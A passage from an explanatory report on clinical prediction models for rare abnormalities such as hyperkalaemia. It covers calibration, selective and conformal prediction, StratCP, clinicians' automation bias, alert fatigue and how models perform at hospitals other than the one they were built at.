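Giving more weight to rare cases in training raised the selective AUROC to 0.764 but more than doubled the calibration error. Lechuga López and colleagues attribute the original failure to miscalibration among patients who have a condition. However, they measured this with calibration error by true class, which is large even for a perfectly calibrated model when the condition is rare. A simpler explanation is prevalence, since withholding predictions raised MedFuse's AUROC for all nine conditions that more than 23% of the training patients had and lowered it for 15 of the other 16.

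| Condition | Prevalence | AUROC | Selective AUROC | Selective AUROC, weighted | ECE | ECE, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acute cerebrovascular disease | 8.0% | 0.856 | 0.560 | 0.872 | 0.88 | 2.38 |
| Acute myocardial infarction | 8.6% | 0.713 | 0.633 | 0.744 | 0.76 | 9.58 |
| Gastrointestinal haemorrhage | 7.1% | 0.665 | 0.606 | 0.731 | 1.05 | 7.21 |
| Fluid and electrolyte disorders | 45.5% | 0.718 | 0.755 | 0.727 | 3.39 | 3.22 |
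| Essential hypertension | 44.1% | 0.676 | 0.714 | 0.684 | 1.86 | 2.25 |

When a condition is rare, a calibrated model gives almost everyone a risk below 50%, so the predictions closest to 50% belong to the patients at highest risk. Withholding those predictions removes most of the cases. The remaining patients all have similarly low risks, so they are hard to rank.

The invented population reproduces both of the study's results. The inflated model stands in for one trained with heavy weights on rare cases. Suppose it and the calibrated model each withhold the most uncertain quarter of their predictions.

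| | Calibrated model | Inflated model |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for all patients | 0.92 | 0.92 |
| True risk of the 2,500 patients withheld | 2% to 50% | 2% or 5% |
| High potassium among them | 215 | 65 |
| AUROC for the remaining patients | 0.77 | 0.96 |

The calibrated model does worse on this score, although its probabilities are exactly right and it refers 215 of the 240 cases. The inflated model does better because it predicts 91% or 98% for the patients at highest risk, which is far enough from 50% to count as certain. Those patients stay in the data and are easy to rank above everyone else, but 340 of the 500 have normal potassium.

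The selective AUROC can therefore rise without the probabilities becoming more trustworthy. In the study, the weighted model's calibration error for myocardial infarction was larger than the condition's prevalence, so its predictions must have been too high for many patients. A hospital that shows doctors the predicted percentage would be worse off with this model until someone recalibrated it. Lechuga López and colleagues are still right that referral by entropy is unsafe for rare conditions. However, their data come from a single hospital's intensive care units, and they describe the gains from weighting as inconsistent.

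### Choosing whom to refer

Weighting raises the predicted risk of average patients to about 50%, so the model declines to answer for them instead of for the patients at highest risk. A hospital can keep its calibrated probabilities and change the range in which the model declines. If doctors order an urgent potassium test at a risk of 10%, the model could decline to answer for patients whose risk is between 5% and 20%. In the invented population, this range contains 800 patients. The 200 patients with a 50% risk fall outside it because they should have the test anyway.

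This range still depends on the predicted risk, so it can't catch a patient whose predicted risk is far too low. Catching that patient requires a score that measures how weakly the data support the prediction. *SafeImpute* (He, Ai and colleagues, 2026) introduces such a score for estimates of missing laboratory values, such as HbA1c, a measure of long-term blood glucose. Its model links each visit to similar visits by other patients. The score rises if randomly removing some of these links changes the estimate, and if the visit has few links to begin with. A similar score could mark a potassium risk of 0.5% as doubtful when the prediction rests on very little data.

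### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction returns a set of possible answers instead of one probability. For potassium, the set can contain "normal", "high", both or neither. The hospital chooses how often the set should contain the true answer, a rate called the coverage, and the method uses past patients with known results to find a cut-off that achieves it.

Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, describe the basic procedure. Each past patient gets a score equal to 1 minus the probability the model gave to the true answer, so a high score means a bad prediction. With n past patients and a target of 90%, the cut-off is the score in position (n + 1) × 0.9, rounded up, counting from the lowest. The set of possible answers for a new patient includes every answer whose score is no higher than the cut-off.

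Suppose nine past patients have these scores:

0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.30, 0.40, 0.80

The position is 10 × 0.9 = 9, so the cut-off is the ninth score, 0.80. The set includes every answer to which the model gives a probability of at least 20%. A new patient with a 3% risk gets "normal", one with an 85% risk gets "high", and one with a 30% risk gets both answers.

The method works even if the model's probabilities are wrong. If the new patient comes from the same population as the other nine, their score is equally likely to have any rank from first to tenth. There is therefore a nine in ten chance that it isn't the highest, in which case the set contains the true answer.

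That 90% is an average over all the groups of past patients that the hospital might have used. *A Critical Perspective on Finite Sample Conformal Prediction Theory in Medical Applications* (2025) warns that an unlucky group can lead to poor coverage for all later patients. With nine past patients, for example, coverage falls below 80% if all nine come from the 80% of patients with the lowest scores, which has a probability of 0.8⁹, or about 13%.

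### Always answering "normal"

A method that returns prediction sets can meet its coverage target without ever including a rare outcome in a set. In EHRSHOT, 97.6% of the potassium results are not high, so a method that always returns "not high" exceeds a 95% coverage target but misses every patient with hyperkalaemia.

Conformal prediction with a good model can come close to this. Suppose a hospital uses the 10,000 invented patients to set the cut-off for the calibrated model, with a 95% target. The cut-off score is 0.20, so a prediction set includes only answers with a probability of at least 80%. For the next 10,000 patients like them, the sets contain the true answer 96.6% of the time, but none contains "high". The 200 patients with a 50% risk get an empty set, which could at least prompt a review. The other 9,800 get "normal", including 140 who have high potassium.

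Singh and colleagues measured the same failure on 15 real datasets, three of them medical. The sets were meant to contain the true answer 90% of the time, but for the rarer class they did so only 30.5% of the time on average. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) found the same problem with photographs of skin lesions, where the sets met the target overall but covered melanoma less often than the target and ordinary moles more often.

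### A guarantee for each class

The remedy is to set a separate cut-off for each answer, using only past patients for whom that answer was true. A hospital would set the cut-off for "high" using patients with high potassium, and the cut-off for "normal" using everyone else. Each group then has its own 95% coverage guarantee. In the benchmark by Singh and colleagues, separate cut-offs raised the average coverage of the rarer class from 30.5% to 92.2%.

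| True risk | Patients | One cut-off | Separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 200 | empty | high |
| 20% | 300 | normal | high |
| 5% | 500 | normal | normal or high |
| 2% | 2,000 | normal | normal or high |
| 0.5% | 2,000 | normal | normal or high |
| 0.1% | 5,000 | normal | normal |

With separate cut-offs, the sets in the invented population contain "high" for 235 of the 240 patients who have high potassium. But for 4,500 patients, almost half of the population, the set contains both answers, so the method leaves them undecided. Another 500 patients get "high" alone, although 340 of them have normal potassium. The guarantee covers patients who have the abnormality, so it works like a minimum sensitivity and doesn't limit the share of false alarms.

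Singh and colleagues suggest acting when the set contains one answer and referring the patient when it contains both or neither. They calculate how little a review must cost for referral to save money. Suppose a missed case costs nine times as much as a needless test, which matches a 10% threshold. In the invented population, acting on the threshold alone costs the equivalent of 1,060 needless tests (340 false alarms and 80 missed cases). The sets reduce this to 385 but require 4,500 reviews. Referral therefore saves money only if a review costs less than 15% of a needless test ((1,060 − 385) / 4,500). For potassium, the obvious review is the blood test itself, so the method would cost more than it saves.

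Each separate cut-off also needs at least 19 cases for a 95% target, because the position (n + 1) × 0.95 must not exceed n, the number of cases. With fewer, no score is large enough to serve as the cut-off, and every patient's set must include "high".

| Target for the rare class | Minimum cases | Potassium results needed at 2.4% prevalence | Admissions needed at 0.9% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
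| 90% | 9 | about 375 | about 1,000 |
| 95% | 19 | about 790 | about 2,100 |
| 99% | 99 | about 4,100 | about 11,000 |

These are minimums. With 19 cases, the cut-off is the score of the case the model predicted worst, so one unusual patient determines everyone's sets. If that patient had a predicted risk of 0.1%, "high" would go into nearly every set. *Conformal Prediction Meets Long-tail Classification* (2025) reports that such noisy cut-offs often make the sets far too large. They can also make the sets too small. With 19 cases, the true coverage has a 13% chance (0.9¹⁹) of being below 90%. With 240 cases, it would usually be between 92% and 98%.

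The cases should also come from different patients, and EHRSHOT's 1,554 high potassium results come from only 405.

A method can meet its coverage target overall but miss it for some patient groups, just as it can for rare answers. In *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026), a study of Alzheimer's disease forecasts, the overall guarantee held, but the predictions covered the true outcome too rarely in high-risk groups. Adjusting the method for each group restored the target for most groups, but not for the rarest, such as people with two copies of the APOE4 risk gene, for whom the researchers had fewer than 20 past cases.

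### StratCP: act on some patients, defer the rest

A doctor about to act on a prediction wants to know how often such predictions are wrong. StratCP, a method from a Harvard group, limits that error rate. Zitnik Lab's *Act or Defer* describes how StratCP uses an existing model's output to divide patients into two groups, without retraining the model.

First, StratCP selects patients whose predictions are reliable enough to act on. The hospital chooses a cap on the false discovery rate, the expected share of wrong calls among those selected. Suppose the call is "platelets below 50", the cap is 5%, and the hospital has 1,000 past patients with known counts and 100 new ones. For each new patient, the method calculates a conformal p-value, which measures how often patients without the condition score as high as this one. A standard version is

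p = (1 + past patients with a count of 50 or more who scored at least as high) / (1,000 + 1)

He and colleagues apply the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure to such p-values to select the largest group of new patients for whom the expected number of wrong calls, divided by the number selected, stays within the cap.

| Lowest score selected | Past patients wrongly scoring this high | p-value | Expected wrong calls among 100 new patients | New patients selected | Estimated share wrong |
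|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 6 | 3.3% |
| 80% | 4 | 0.005 | 0.5 | 8 | 6.2% |

If these are the only two options, the procedure selects the six patients who score 90% or more. Selection is harder for a rare condition because few new patients are candidates. If only one of the 100 had a high score, even the smallest possible p-value (1/1,001) would imply 0.1 wrong calls for one patient selected, or 10%. Under a 5% cap, the procedure couldn't select that patient, however high the score, unless the hospital had at least 1,999 past patients.

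StratCP then returns a set of possible answers for each remaining patient. An ordinary conformal cut-off would be misleading because these patients are harder to predict than average. If the sets contained the true answer for 99% of the 600 easiest patients in a group of 1,000 and for 89% of the other 400, overall coverage would be 95%, but coverage would be only 89% among the deferred patients a doctor reviews. StratCP therefore applies its selection rule to past patients too, and calculates the new cut-off using only those it would have deferred.

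The hospital can also specify which grades belong together, so that the sets make medical sense. For platelet counts, a set containing "moderate" and "severe" is more useful than one containing "normal" and "severe". The method then adds answers in that order while keeping the coverage guarantee.

A version of *Act or Defer* for EHR foundation models tests StratCP on EHRSHOT, with platelet severity among the tasks. It reports that StratCP controlled the false discovery rate for each class and that the prediction sets for deferred patients had valid coverage. The gains were largest for rarer and more serious classes, which is encouraging for severe thrombocytopenia. But a method that selects nobody would control the false discovery rate too, so a hospital also needs to know how many patients with severe thrombocytopenia StratCP selects.

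The extra control reduced errors in a study of brain tumours. Zitnik Lab used StratCP to predict from microscope slides whether a tumour has an IDH mutation, which affects its classification. With errors capped at 5%, 4.6% of StratCP's mutation calls were wrong, against 9.6% for standard conformal prediction. *From predictions to error-controlled decisions* (Jin, Moon and Zitnik) explains that the standard method counted a call as confident when its set held a single answer. That rule does not limit false alarms among the confident calls, as in the invented population, where most of the "high" sets were wrong.

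Controlling the error rate doesn't always reduce the number of patients selected. Across 39 eye conditions, StratCP selected 119 patients on average, with 4.8% of calls wrong, while the standard method selected 98, with 4.0% wrong. Both error rates stayed under the cap, but StratCP's was closer to it.

### Setting the cap for a rare outcome

A 5% error cap would be the wrong choice for the invented potassium patients. The highest true risk is 50%, so no group of "high" calls could be 95% correct, and StratCP would select nobody for one. The cap would not limit "normal" calls, because calling all 10,000 patients normal is wrong only 2.4% of the time. StratCP could select everyone as normal and still meet its guarantee, while missing all 240 cases.

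The cap on the error rate among "normal" calls must therefore be well below the prevalence. With a cap of 0.3%, the method could call "normal" the 7,000 patients with a risk of 0.5% or less, 15 of whom have high potassium. The coverage guarantee for deferred patients has a similar weakness because it holds only on average over all of them. If few deferred patients have severe thrombocytopenia, the prediction sets can leave out "severe" for most of those who do and still meet the guarantee.

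Bai and Jin (2026), in *Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control*, distinguish a limit on the error per selected patient from a limit on the total error over all patients. The total can be small even when every selected prediction is wrong. If a model predicted high potassium in 20 of 1,000 patients and was wrong about all 20, the total error would be 2%, below a 5% limit. They recommend the limit per selected patient when a hospital wants to act only on low-risk predictions, and the limit on the total when it has a fixed budget for errors.

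Their method can also give each error a weight from 0 to 1. A hospital could give a missed case of severe hyperkalaemia a weight of 1 and a needless blood test a weight of 0.1, so that the limit reflects harm to patients instead of the number of mistakes. Someone still has to choose these weights, as with the threshold probability.

### Past and future patients must be alike

These guarantees all assume exchangeability, meaning that new patients could have come from the same pool as the past patients used to set the cut-offs. Zitnik Lab therefore asks for labelled data from wherever the hospital will use the method. EHRSHOT wouldn't be enough even for Stanford's wards, because its patients aren't typical of the patients there.

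A change in prevalence alone can push the false discovery rate above its cap. Suppose a hospital sets a score cutoff at which 95% of "high potassium" calls are right on its wards, then uses the same cutoff in the outpatient clinic from the earlier example, where the odds of high potassium are about a fifth as high. Under the same assumptions as before, the odds that a call is right fall in proportion, from 19:1 to about 4:1. About 20% of the calls would then be wrong, four times the 5% cap.

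The separate guarantee for each answer would still hold after this change, because the hospital calculates each cut-off within one group, so the proportion of cases doesn't affect it. The guarantee would fail if the cases themselves looked different, for example if drugs caused the high potassium in the clinic's patients and kidney failure caused it in the ward's. Bai and Jin extend their method to populations with a different mix of patients, but the extension works only if patients with the same record have the same risk in both.

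The assumption also fails for untested patients. A hospital can set its cut-offs only from patients who had a blood test, and doctors order tests for patients they are worried about. If the model then helps decide who needs no test, it will be used on the patients missing from the past data.

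## Do clinicians act better when a model shows its uncertainty?

Showing a model's uncertainty can improve decisions, but less reliably than advocates of calibration assume. People are more likely to follow advice given with high confidence, which helps if the confidence is justified and misleads them if it isn't. Warnings about rare outcomes are also hard to act on, because even well-calibrated ones may show a low probability and most turn out to be false alarms.

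The decision mathematics assumes a doctor who reads the predicted risk, adjusts it for information the model didn't use, compares it with the threshold and acts. If a model correctly gives a patient an 8% risk of high potassium, and the doctor's threshold for ordering an urgent test is 5%, the patient should have the test. But calibration doesn't stop the doctor from overlooking the number, distrusting it, or dismissing 8% as "unlikely".

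### Five ways to describe an AI's performance

Gurney, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Confidence Scores*, argue that doctors need to know how well a model has done on past cases like the current one. They base this on an experiment with 272 participants, in which telling people the AI's overall accuracy did not improve their decisions but telling them its accuracy on similar cases did. They add that this information was especially valuable when the AI was wrong but confident.

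*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment in full. The participants were American adults recruited through a website for paid research, not clinicians, and the task was not medical. They looked at facts about a person, such as age, job and working hours, and guessed whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. Each participant did ten practice cases and then 40 that counted, and learned after every answer whether it was right.

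One group worked without a model, and the other four saw predictions from a random forest that was right in 32 of the 40 cases. The researchers chose the cases so that the forest was confident in four of its eight mistakes and unsure in the other four.

| What participants saw | Average score | Followed correct advice | Followed confident errors | Followed unsure errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
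| Prediction only | 79.0% | 93% | 84% | 63% |
| Prediction and overall accuracy (80%) | 79.6% | 94% | 88% | 70% |
| Prediction and confidence in this case | 82.5% | 96% | 94% | 50% |
| Prediction, overall accuracy and accuracy on similar cases | 81.5% | 97% | 91% | 48% |

The last three columns are estimates calculated from the team's regressions, for a participant of roughly average age and practice score.

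Participants who saw the confidence score or the similar-case accuracy got about 33 answers right, compared with 31 for people working alone. The similar-case group did no better than the confidence group, so this experiment is no reason to prefer either display.

The claim about confident errors is also weaker than it sounds. Both displays made people more likely to follow these errors than the prediction alone did. The increase was slightly smaller with the similar-case display than with the confidence score, but the difference was not statistically significant. The similar-case display could hardly have warned people about these errors, because the researchers chose cases in which similar-case accuracy was high whenever confidence was high.

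Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues (2026), in *Too Sure for Our Own Good*, tested the effect of calibration directly by giving 184 members of the public 20 logic puzzles. Participants answered each puzzle, saw advice labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was scripted to be right half the time. When its confidence matched its correctness, accuracy rose by 20 percentage points. When the advice was confident but wrong, or unsure but right, accuracy rose by only 2 points.

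This is good evidence that the usefulness of a confidence display depends on its calibration. But the miscalibration was extreme, because the confidence labels were reversed. A hospital model trained on balanced data overstates every risk but still ranks patients correctly, so its percentages would probably mislead doctors less often than these labels did.

### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

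*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest recent experiment with hospital staff. In it, 259 clinicians in nine US states chose treatments for patients with acute respiratory failure, based on descriptions of real cases. An AI scored the likelihood of pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease from 0 to 100. When the AI was wrong, clinicians who saw its scores chose the right treatment 50% of the time, compared with 62% for those working without AI. They missed more necessary treatments (41% against 31%) and chose more unnecessary ones (55% against 40%).

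A second group saw the message "the model defers to you" in place of the wrong scores. Their accuracy was 55%, and their rate of needless treatment returned to normal. But they still missed 42% of necessary treatments, although each had confirmed beforehand that the message did not indicate whether the patient had the condition. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some clinicians took the missing score as a sign that the condition was absent. So a hospital whose model withholds some predictions can't assume staff will judge those patients as they would without a model.

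Three other studies measured the harm from wrong advice. *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems* tested 223 dermatologists. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* tested people reading X-rays, including students. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026) describes an older experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with help from a simulated AI.

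| Participants | Accuracy with wrong advice | Did experience or training protect them? |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital clinicians | 62% → 50% | Physicians lost 10 points, and nurse practitioners and physician assistants lost 18 |
| Dermatologists | Down 7 points | Early-career and established doctors did not differ significantly in their overall gain from AI |
| X-ray readers | Down 4.8 points | Students lost 9.6 points |
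| Radiologists | 82% → 46% (very experienced) | Inexperienced readers fell from 80% to 20% |

Experience usually reduced the damage but did not remove it. The largest drop in accuracy was among the radiologists. To build their trust, the researchers had first shown them ten cases in which the AI was always right. A model for a rare abnormality builds trust in the same way, because its reassuring predictions are right for hundreds of patients in a row before one is wrong.

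Doctors trained in AI can also be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, those who received ChatGPT advice with deliberate errors reasoned significantly worse than those who received error-free advice. The trial can't show whether the course helped, because every participant had taken it.

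Some studies found little harm from AI advice. In a randomised trial of an AI for lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), accuracy fell after AI assistance in only 0.6% of observations. The model therefore rarely misled doctors, but because the percentage includes all the observations in which the AI was right, we can't tell from it how often they caught its mistakes. In *2-Factor Retrieval for Improved Human-AI Decision Making in Radiology* (2024), clinicians who saw wrong advice about chest X-rays were right about 25% of the time, the same as without AI. They usually misread those images even without AI, so the wrong advice could not lower their accuracy much.

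### Does a confidence display protect clinicians?

There is little evidence from clinicians. Rezaeian, Bayrak and Asan (2025), in *Explainability and AI Confidence in Clinical Decision Support Systems*, asked 28 breast cancer clinicians to diagnose ultrasound images with help from an AI that was right 81% of the time. High confidence scores increased trust and led the clinicians to rely on the AI too much, which lowered their accuracy. When scores were low, they agreed with the AI less and took longer. Every participant saw the types of display in the same order, so practice or tiredness may explain some of the differences between them.

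In *Explainable Uncertainty Estimation for Reliable Medical AI* (2026), five experts classified blood cells with the model's uncertainty score on the screen. When the model's prediction was wrong, they agreed with it in 12 of 30 responses. The researchers conclude that uncertainty scores alone don't prevent overreliance. That is probably right, but the study had no comparison group without the score, so the score may have prevented some errors.

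Other signs of reliability can be more persuasive than a number. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered clinical questions alone and then with a language model, and their accuracy rose from 71% to 83%. A supporting citation made them trust the model's advice more whether or not it was correct. With a citation, physicians who had been wrong adopted correct advice 77% of the time, up from 34%, but those who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time, down from 92%.

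Explanations can have the same effect. Xuhai Xu of Columbia University and colleagues compared how clinicians and lay people diagnosed skin conditions with AI. According to DHInsights, wrong advice lowered participants' accuracy by 21.1% when a language model explained it and by 14.6% when they saw only the answer. HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis* reports that clinicians resisted wrong advice better than lay people and did best when they saw only the prediction. People also relied on the AI more if they saw the explanation before forming their own view.

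### Combining a prediction with other evidence

Doctors can also give a prediction too little weight. In *AI adoption by human experts*, Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026) gave 372 Danish family doctors descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection. The doctors estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated it again. Half the experiment presented the result as a urine dipstick and half as an AI prediction, both with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 60%.

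By Bayes' rule, a positive result doubles the odds of infection (0.8 / 0.4), and a negative result divides them by three (0.2 / 0.6). A doctor who starts at 50% should therefore move up to 67% or down to 25%.

On average, the doctors changed their estimates by 18.5 percentage points after a dipstick result but by only 10.9 after an AI result. About a third of them largely ignored the AI. The doctors responded to positive AI results about as much as Bayes' rule requires but too little to negative ones, and they prescribed antibiotics more often after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick. If doctors treat a potassium model the same way, they will order some unnecessary tests for patients the model correctly rates as low risk.

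The doctors also counted the same evidence twice. When they saw both results and knew that the AI had already used the dipstick result, they changed their estimates almost as much as if the results were independent. Doctors could make the same mistake with a potassium model. If the model gives a patient an 8% risk mainly because of poor kidney function, a doctor who raises that estimate because of the patient's kidneys will overstate the risk.

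### When the correct probability is low

An 8% risk of high potassium is more than three times the EHRSHOT average. A doctor who sees only the 8%, and is used to thinking of that as a small chance, may be reassured by a prediction that should have prompted a test.

Alerts cause the opposite problem. If a model's alert threshold is 10% and a doctor gets ten alerts, each for a patient with a 10% risk, there is a 35% chance (0.9¹⁰) that none of the patients is a case. The doctor may reasonably conclude that the alerts are useless, even though the model is working as intended.

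Hospital staff already dismiss most alerts from their computer systems. These are measured rates for alerts about prescriptions:

| Alerts | Share overridden |
|---|---|
| Drugs unsuitable for a patient's kidney function, 4,120 alerts | 78% |
| The same alerts, prescribers who received 20 or fewer | 70% |
| The same alerts, prescribers who received more than 20 | 90.5% |
| Kidney-related alerts, range across studies | 74% to 97% |
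| Drug interactions, median | 87% |
| All medication alerts in one emergency department | 64% |

The first three rows come from *Understanding physicians' behavior toward alerts about nephrotoxic medications in outpatients*. The range comes from the systematic review *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, the median from *Using shared clinical decision support to reduce adverse drug events*, and the emergency department figure from *Alert Override Patterns With a Medication Clinical Decision Support System*.

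The kidney alerts are the closest match to potassium because a laboratory value triggers them. Overriding an alert is often correct, but researchers judged only 29% of the 289 kidney alert overrides they checked to be appropriate. Prescribers who received many alerts overrode them at a higher rate. This fits alert fatigue, in which people stop responding because they get too many warnings, but these prescribers may simply have had more patients with long-standing kidney disease.

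All of these alerts follow fixed rules, so the rates may not carry over to a prediction model. But alarms for deteriorating patients have produced similar behaviour. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of such alerts, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. Frequent false alarms led staff to ignore warnings, including some that could have signalled real deterioration, and sometimes to switch the alarms off.

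Alert fatigue can cancel much of a model's benefit. In the invented population, the calibrated model sends 500 alerts at a 10% threshold, and 160 of those patients have high potassium. If staff dismissed 78% of the alerts at random, they would do 110 tests and find only about 35 cases. At a 30% threshold, the model would send 200 alerts, and half would be correct. If staff acted on 40% of those, they would do 80 tests and find 40 cases. A hospital may therefore do better with a higher threshold than the decision mathematics gives, if staff respond more often when alerts are fewer and more accurate.

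### Percentages, bands and other displays

A hospital could show the patient's 8% risk in several ways.

| Form | What the doctor sees | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | 8% | Looks low without the average for comparison |
| Natural frequency | 8 in 100 patients like this have high potassium, compared with 2 in 100 overall | Takes longer to read |
| Risk band | Raised risk | Can put 8% and 50% in the same group |
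| Interval | 8% (3% to 18%) | Doesn't say what to do if the threshold lies inside it |
| Recommended action | Send an urgent potassium test | Hides how likely the abnormality is |

None of the experiments above compared all of these forms, and none tested natural frequencies or intervals on clinicians. A good argument for frequencies is that people often neglect how common an outcome is, and this form shows the average risk next to the patient's own.

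Fregosi and colleagues chose the labels high, medium and low because people interpret percentages inconsistently. Some earlier studies treated 75% as high confidence and others as medium. But labels also need cut-offs, and cut-offs that suit common outcomes can miss rare ones. *Development of Machine Learning Systems to Predict Cancer-Related Symptoms* simulated alarms for nine symptoms in cancer patients. With a single threshold of 41%, the system never raised an alarm for anxiety or nausea, the two symptoms that worsened least often. With its own threshold of 23%, the nausea alarm was right 28.5% of the time, about three times the 9.2% prevalence.

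Jabbour and colleagues avoided this by rescaling their scores so that 50 was the threshold for a positive prediction for every condition. Rescaling makes a rare risk look as serious as it is, but the score is no longer a probability. If a potassium model had a 10% threshold, a patient with a 10% risk would get a score of 50, and a doctor who read that as a 50% risk might start treatment too early.

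Timing also matters. Xu's results suggest asking doctors for their own judgment before showing them the AI's, which is practical for a diagnosis but harder for an alert. In *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, staff said they quickly dismissed alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason.

### A prompt instead of a probability

Some would give doctors a recommendation instead of a probability. On this view, a doctor deciding whether to order a potassium test needs to know only which side of the threshold the patient is on, so "send an urgent potassium test" is better than any percentage. The hospital can choose the threshold in advance, and doctors can't misread a figure such as 8% as reassuring. Huang and colleagues used a positive or negative result partly because an earlier experiment by Agarwal and colleagues had found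 that intermediate AI assessments can make decisions worse. The Taiwanese trial of ECG alerts also suggests that a prompt can speed up treatment for the patients it correctly flags.

The main objection to a prompt is that it hides differences in risk that busy staff need to see. Of the calibrated model's 500 alerts, 200 are for patients with a 50% risk and 300 are for patients with a 20% risk. If staff have time for only 200 tests and every alert looks the same, they will find about 64 cases. If they can see the risks, they can test the 200 patients at highest risk and find about 100. A doctor may also know something the model doesn't, such as that the patient stopped a potassium-raising drug that morning, and can't weigh that properly against an instruction that gives no risk. The prompt still depends on the model being calibrated at the threshold.

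For a blood test, the best choice is probably a prompt with the risk beside it: "Send an urgent potassium test. Risk 20%, average 2.4%." The prompt makes the next step clear even to a doctor who would misread the percentage, and the number helps doctors choose between patients. Doctors should still wait for the blood result before giving insulin, unless the patient's ECG already shows an emergency.

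## What should a hospital check before it switches a model on?

A hospital should test a model on its own patients before staff see any predictions, because a model calibrated where its developers built it can be badly wrong elsewhere. The hospital can start with past admissions, whose outcomes it knows, and then run the model silently on live data. It should compare predicted and observed risk near the threshold for acting and in the main patient groups, correct the probabilities if necessary, and agree beforehand what would make it switch the model off. Collecting enough cases is the slowest part when the abnormality is rare.

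### Why calibration doesn't carry over

Hospitals treat different patients, so an outcome can be much more common at one than at another. Guo and colleagues report that six of their eight outcomes were 1.3 to 6 times as common in MIMIC as at SickKids. The MIMIC patients had a median age of 56 and had come through intensive care or an emergency department, while the SickKids patients had a median age of 7. The last column below shows the true risk for a MIMIC patient when a model calibrated at SickKids predicts 10%. Like the earlier outpatient clinic example, the calculation assumes that only the prevalence differs.

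| Outcome | Prevalence, SickKids | Prevalence, MIMIC | True risk in MIMIC when the model predicts 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.6% | 3.6% | 42% |
| Sodium below 125 | 0.2% | 0.9% | 29% |
| Platelets below 50 | 1.9% | 3.1% | 15% |
| Potassium above 7 | 0.9% | 0.9% | 9% |
| Readmission within 30 days | 6.0% | 0.6% | 1% |

Two general hospitals in the same city would differ less than this. The readmission rate in MIMIC is implausibly low for adults this ill, so it probably reflects which readmissions the dataset records. A difference in record-keeping miscalibrates the model just as a difference in patients does.

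The Stanford foundation model had low calibration errors at both hospitals, but Guo's team fitted its final logistic regression on each hospital's own patients, so these results aren't evidence that calibration carries over from one hospital to another.

Hospitals also differ in which patients their doctors test, and a patient who never has a potassium test usually counts as normal in the data. Suppose that 3% of patients at two hospitals have high potassium, and that Hospital A tests 95% of its patients while Hospital B tests 80%. If doctors chose whom to test at random, A would record a rate of 2.85% and B a rate of 2.4%. A model calibrated on A's records would then seem to overstate risk at B by about a fifth, although it slightly understates the true risk. In practice doctors test the patients they worry about, so the gap would be smaller.

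Test orders can also mislead a model when they are used as inputs. A gradient boosting machine that counts codes may learn that several potassium tests in two days indicate a worried doctor. At a hospital that tests everyone every morning, the same count does not indicate concern, and the model would overstate most patients' risk.

Medical practice also changes over the years. If doctors follow the UK guideline's new, lower potassium level for starting a binder, fewer patients should reach a potassium above 7, and a model trained on earlier patients will start to overstate the risk. New laboratory machines and new diagnosis codes can cause similar errors.

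### Epic's sepsis model and what followed

The best-known failure of this kind involved a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a large American supplier of hospital record systems, developed it on data from 2013 to 2015, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues published an independent test on 38,455 admissions to Michigan Medicine, mostly from 2019. They found that the model was poorly calibrated and had an AUROC of 0.63, well below the 0.76 to 0.83 Epic had reported. It missed 67% of the 2,552 admissions with sepsis, yet it raised alerts in 18% of all admissions, and only about one alert in eight was correct.

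Those figures describe an old version of one model and don't show how well Epic's current product works. But later tests of other models show the same pattern. *Early Warning Systems for Acute Kidney Injury Prediction Before Clinical Onset* (Bakhit, Elsheikh and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 models that predict sudden kidney injury one or two days ahead. One of them, also from Epic, had an AUROC of 0.76 in an independent test on 39,891 hospital stays, again below the company's own estimates. It was better at ruling out low-risk patients than at finding high-risk ones.

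In the review, AUROCs ranged from 0.72 to 0.99 on the developers' own data and from 0.58 to 0.87 on new data. One intensive care model had an AUROC of 0.72 on its developers' data, 0.58 in a set of American units and 0.80 at a Chinese hospital. A hospital considering that model could not have predicted its own AUROC from the results elsewhere.

### Two laboratory models tested on new patients

*Developing prediction models for electrolyte abnormalities in patients indicated for antihypertensive therapy* (Wang, Koshiaris and colleagues, 2025) describes STRATIFY-Hyperkalaemia, a model for people who may need blood pressure drugs. It uses 23 facts about a patient, such as kidney function, diabetes and current medicines, to predict whether their potassium will rise above 5.5 within one, five or ten years. The researchers developed it on data from 1.8 million primary care patients. A separate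 team then tested it on 3.8 million others, whose practices used different record software.

The main result was the observed-to-expected ratio, the number of cases that occurred divided by the number the model predicted. A ratio of 1 is ideal, and a higher one means the model understated risk.

| Measure | 1 year | 5 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed-to-expected ratio | 1.04 | 1.10 | 1.16 |
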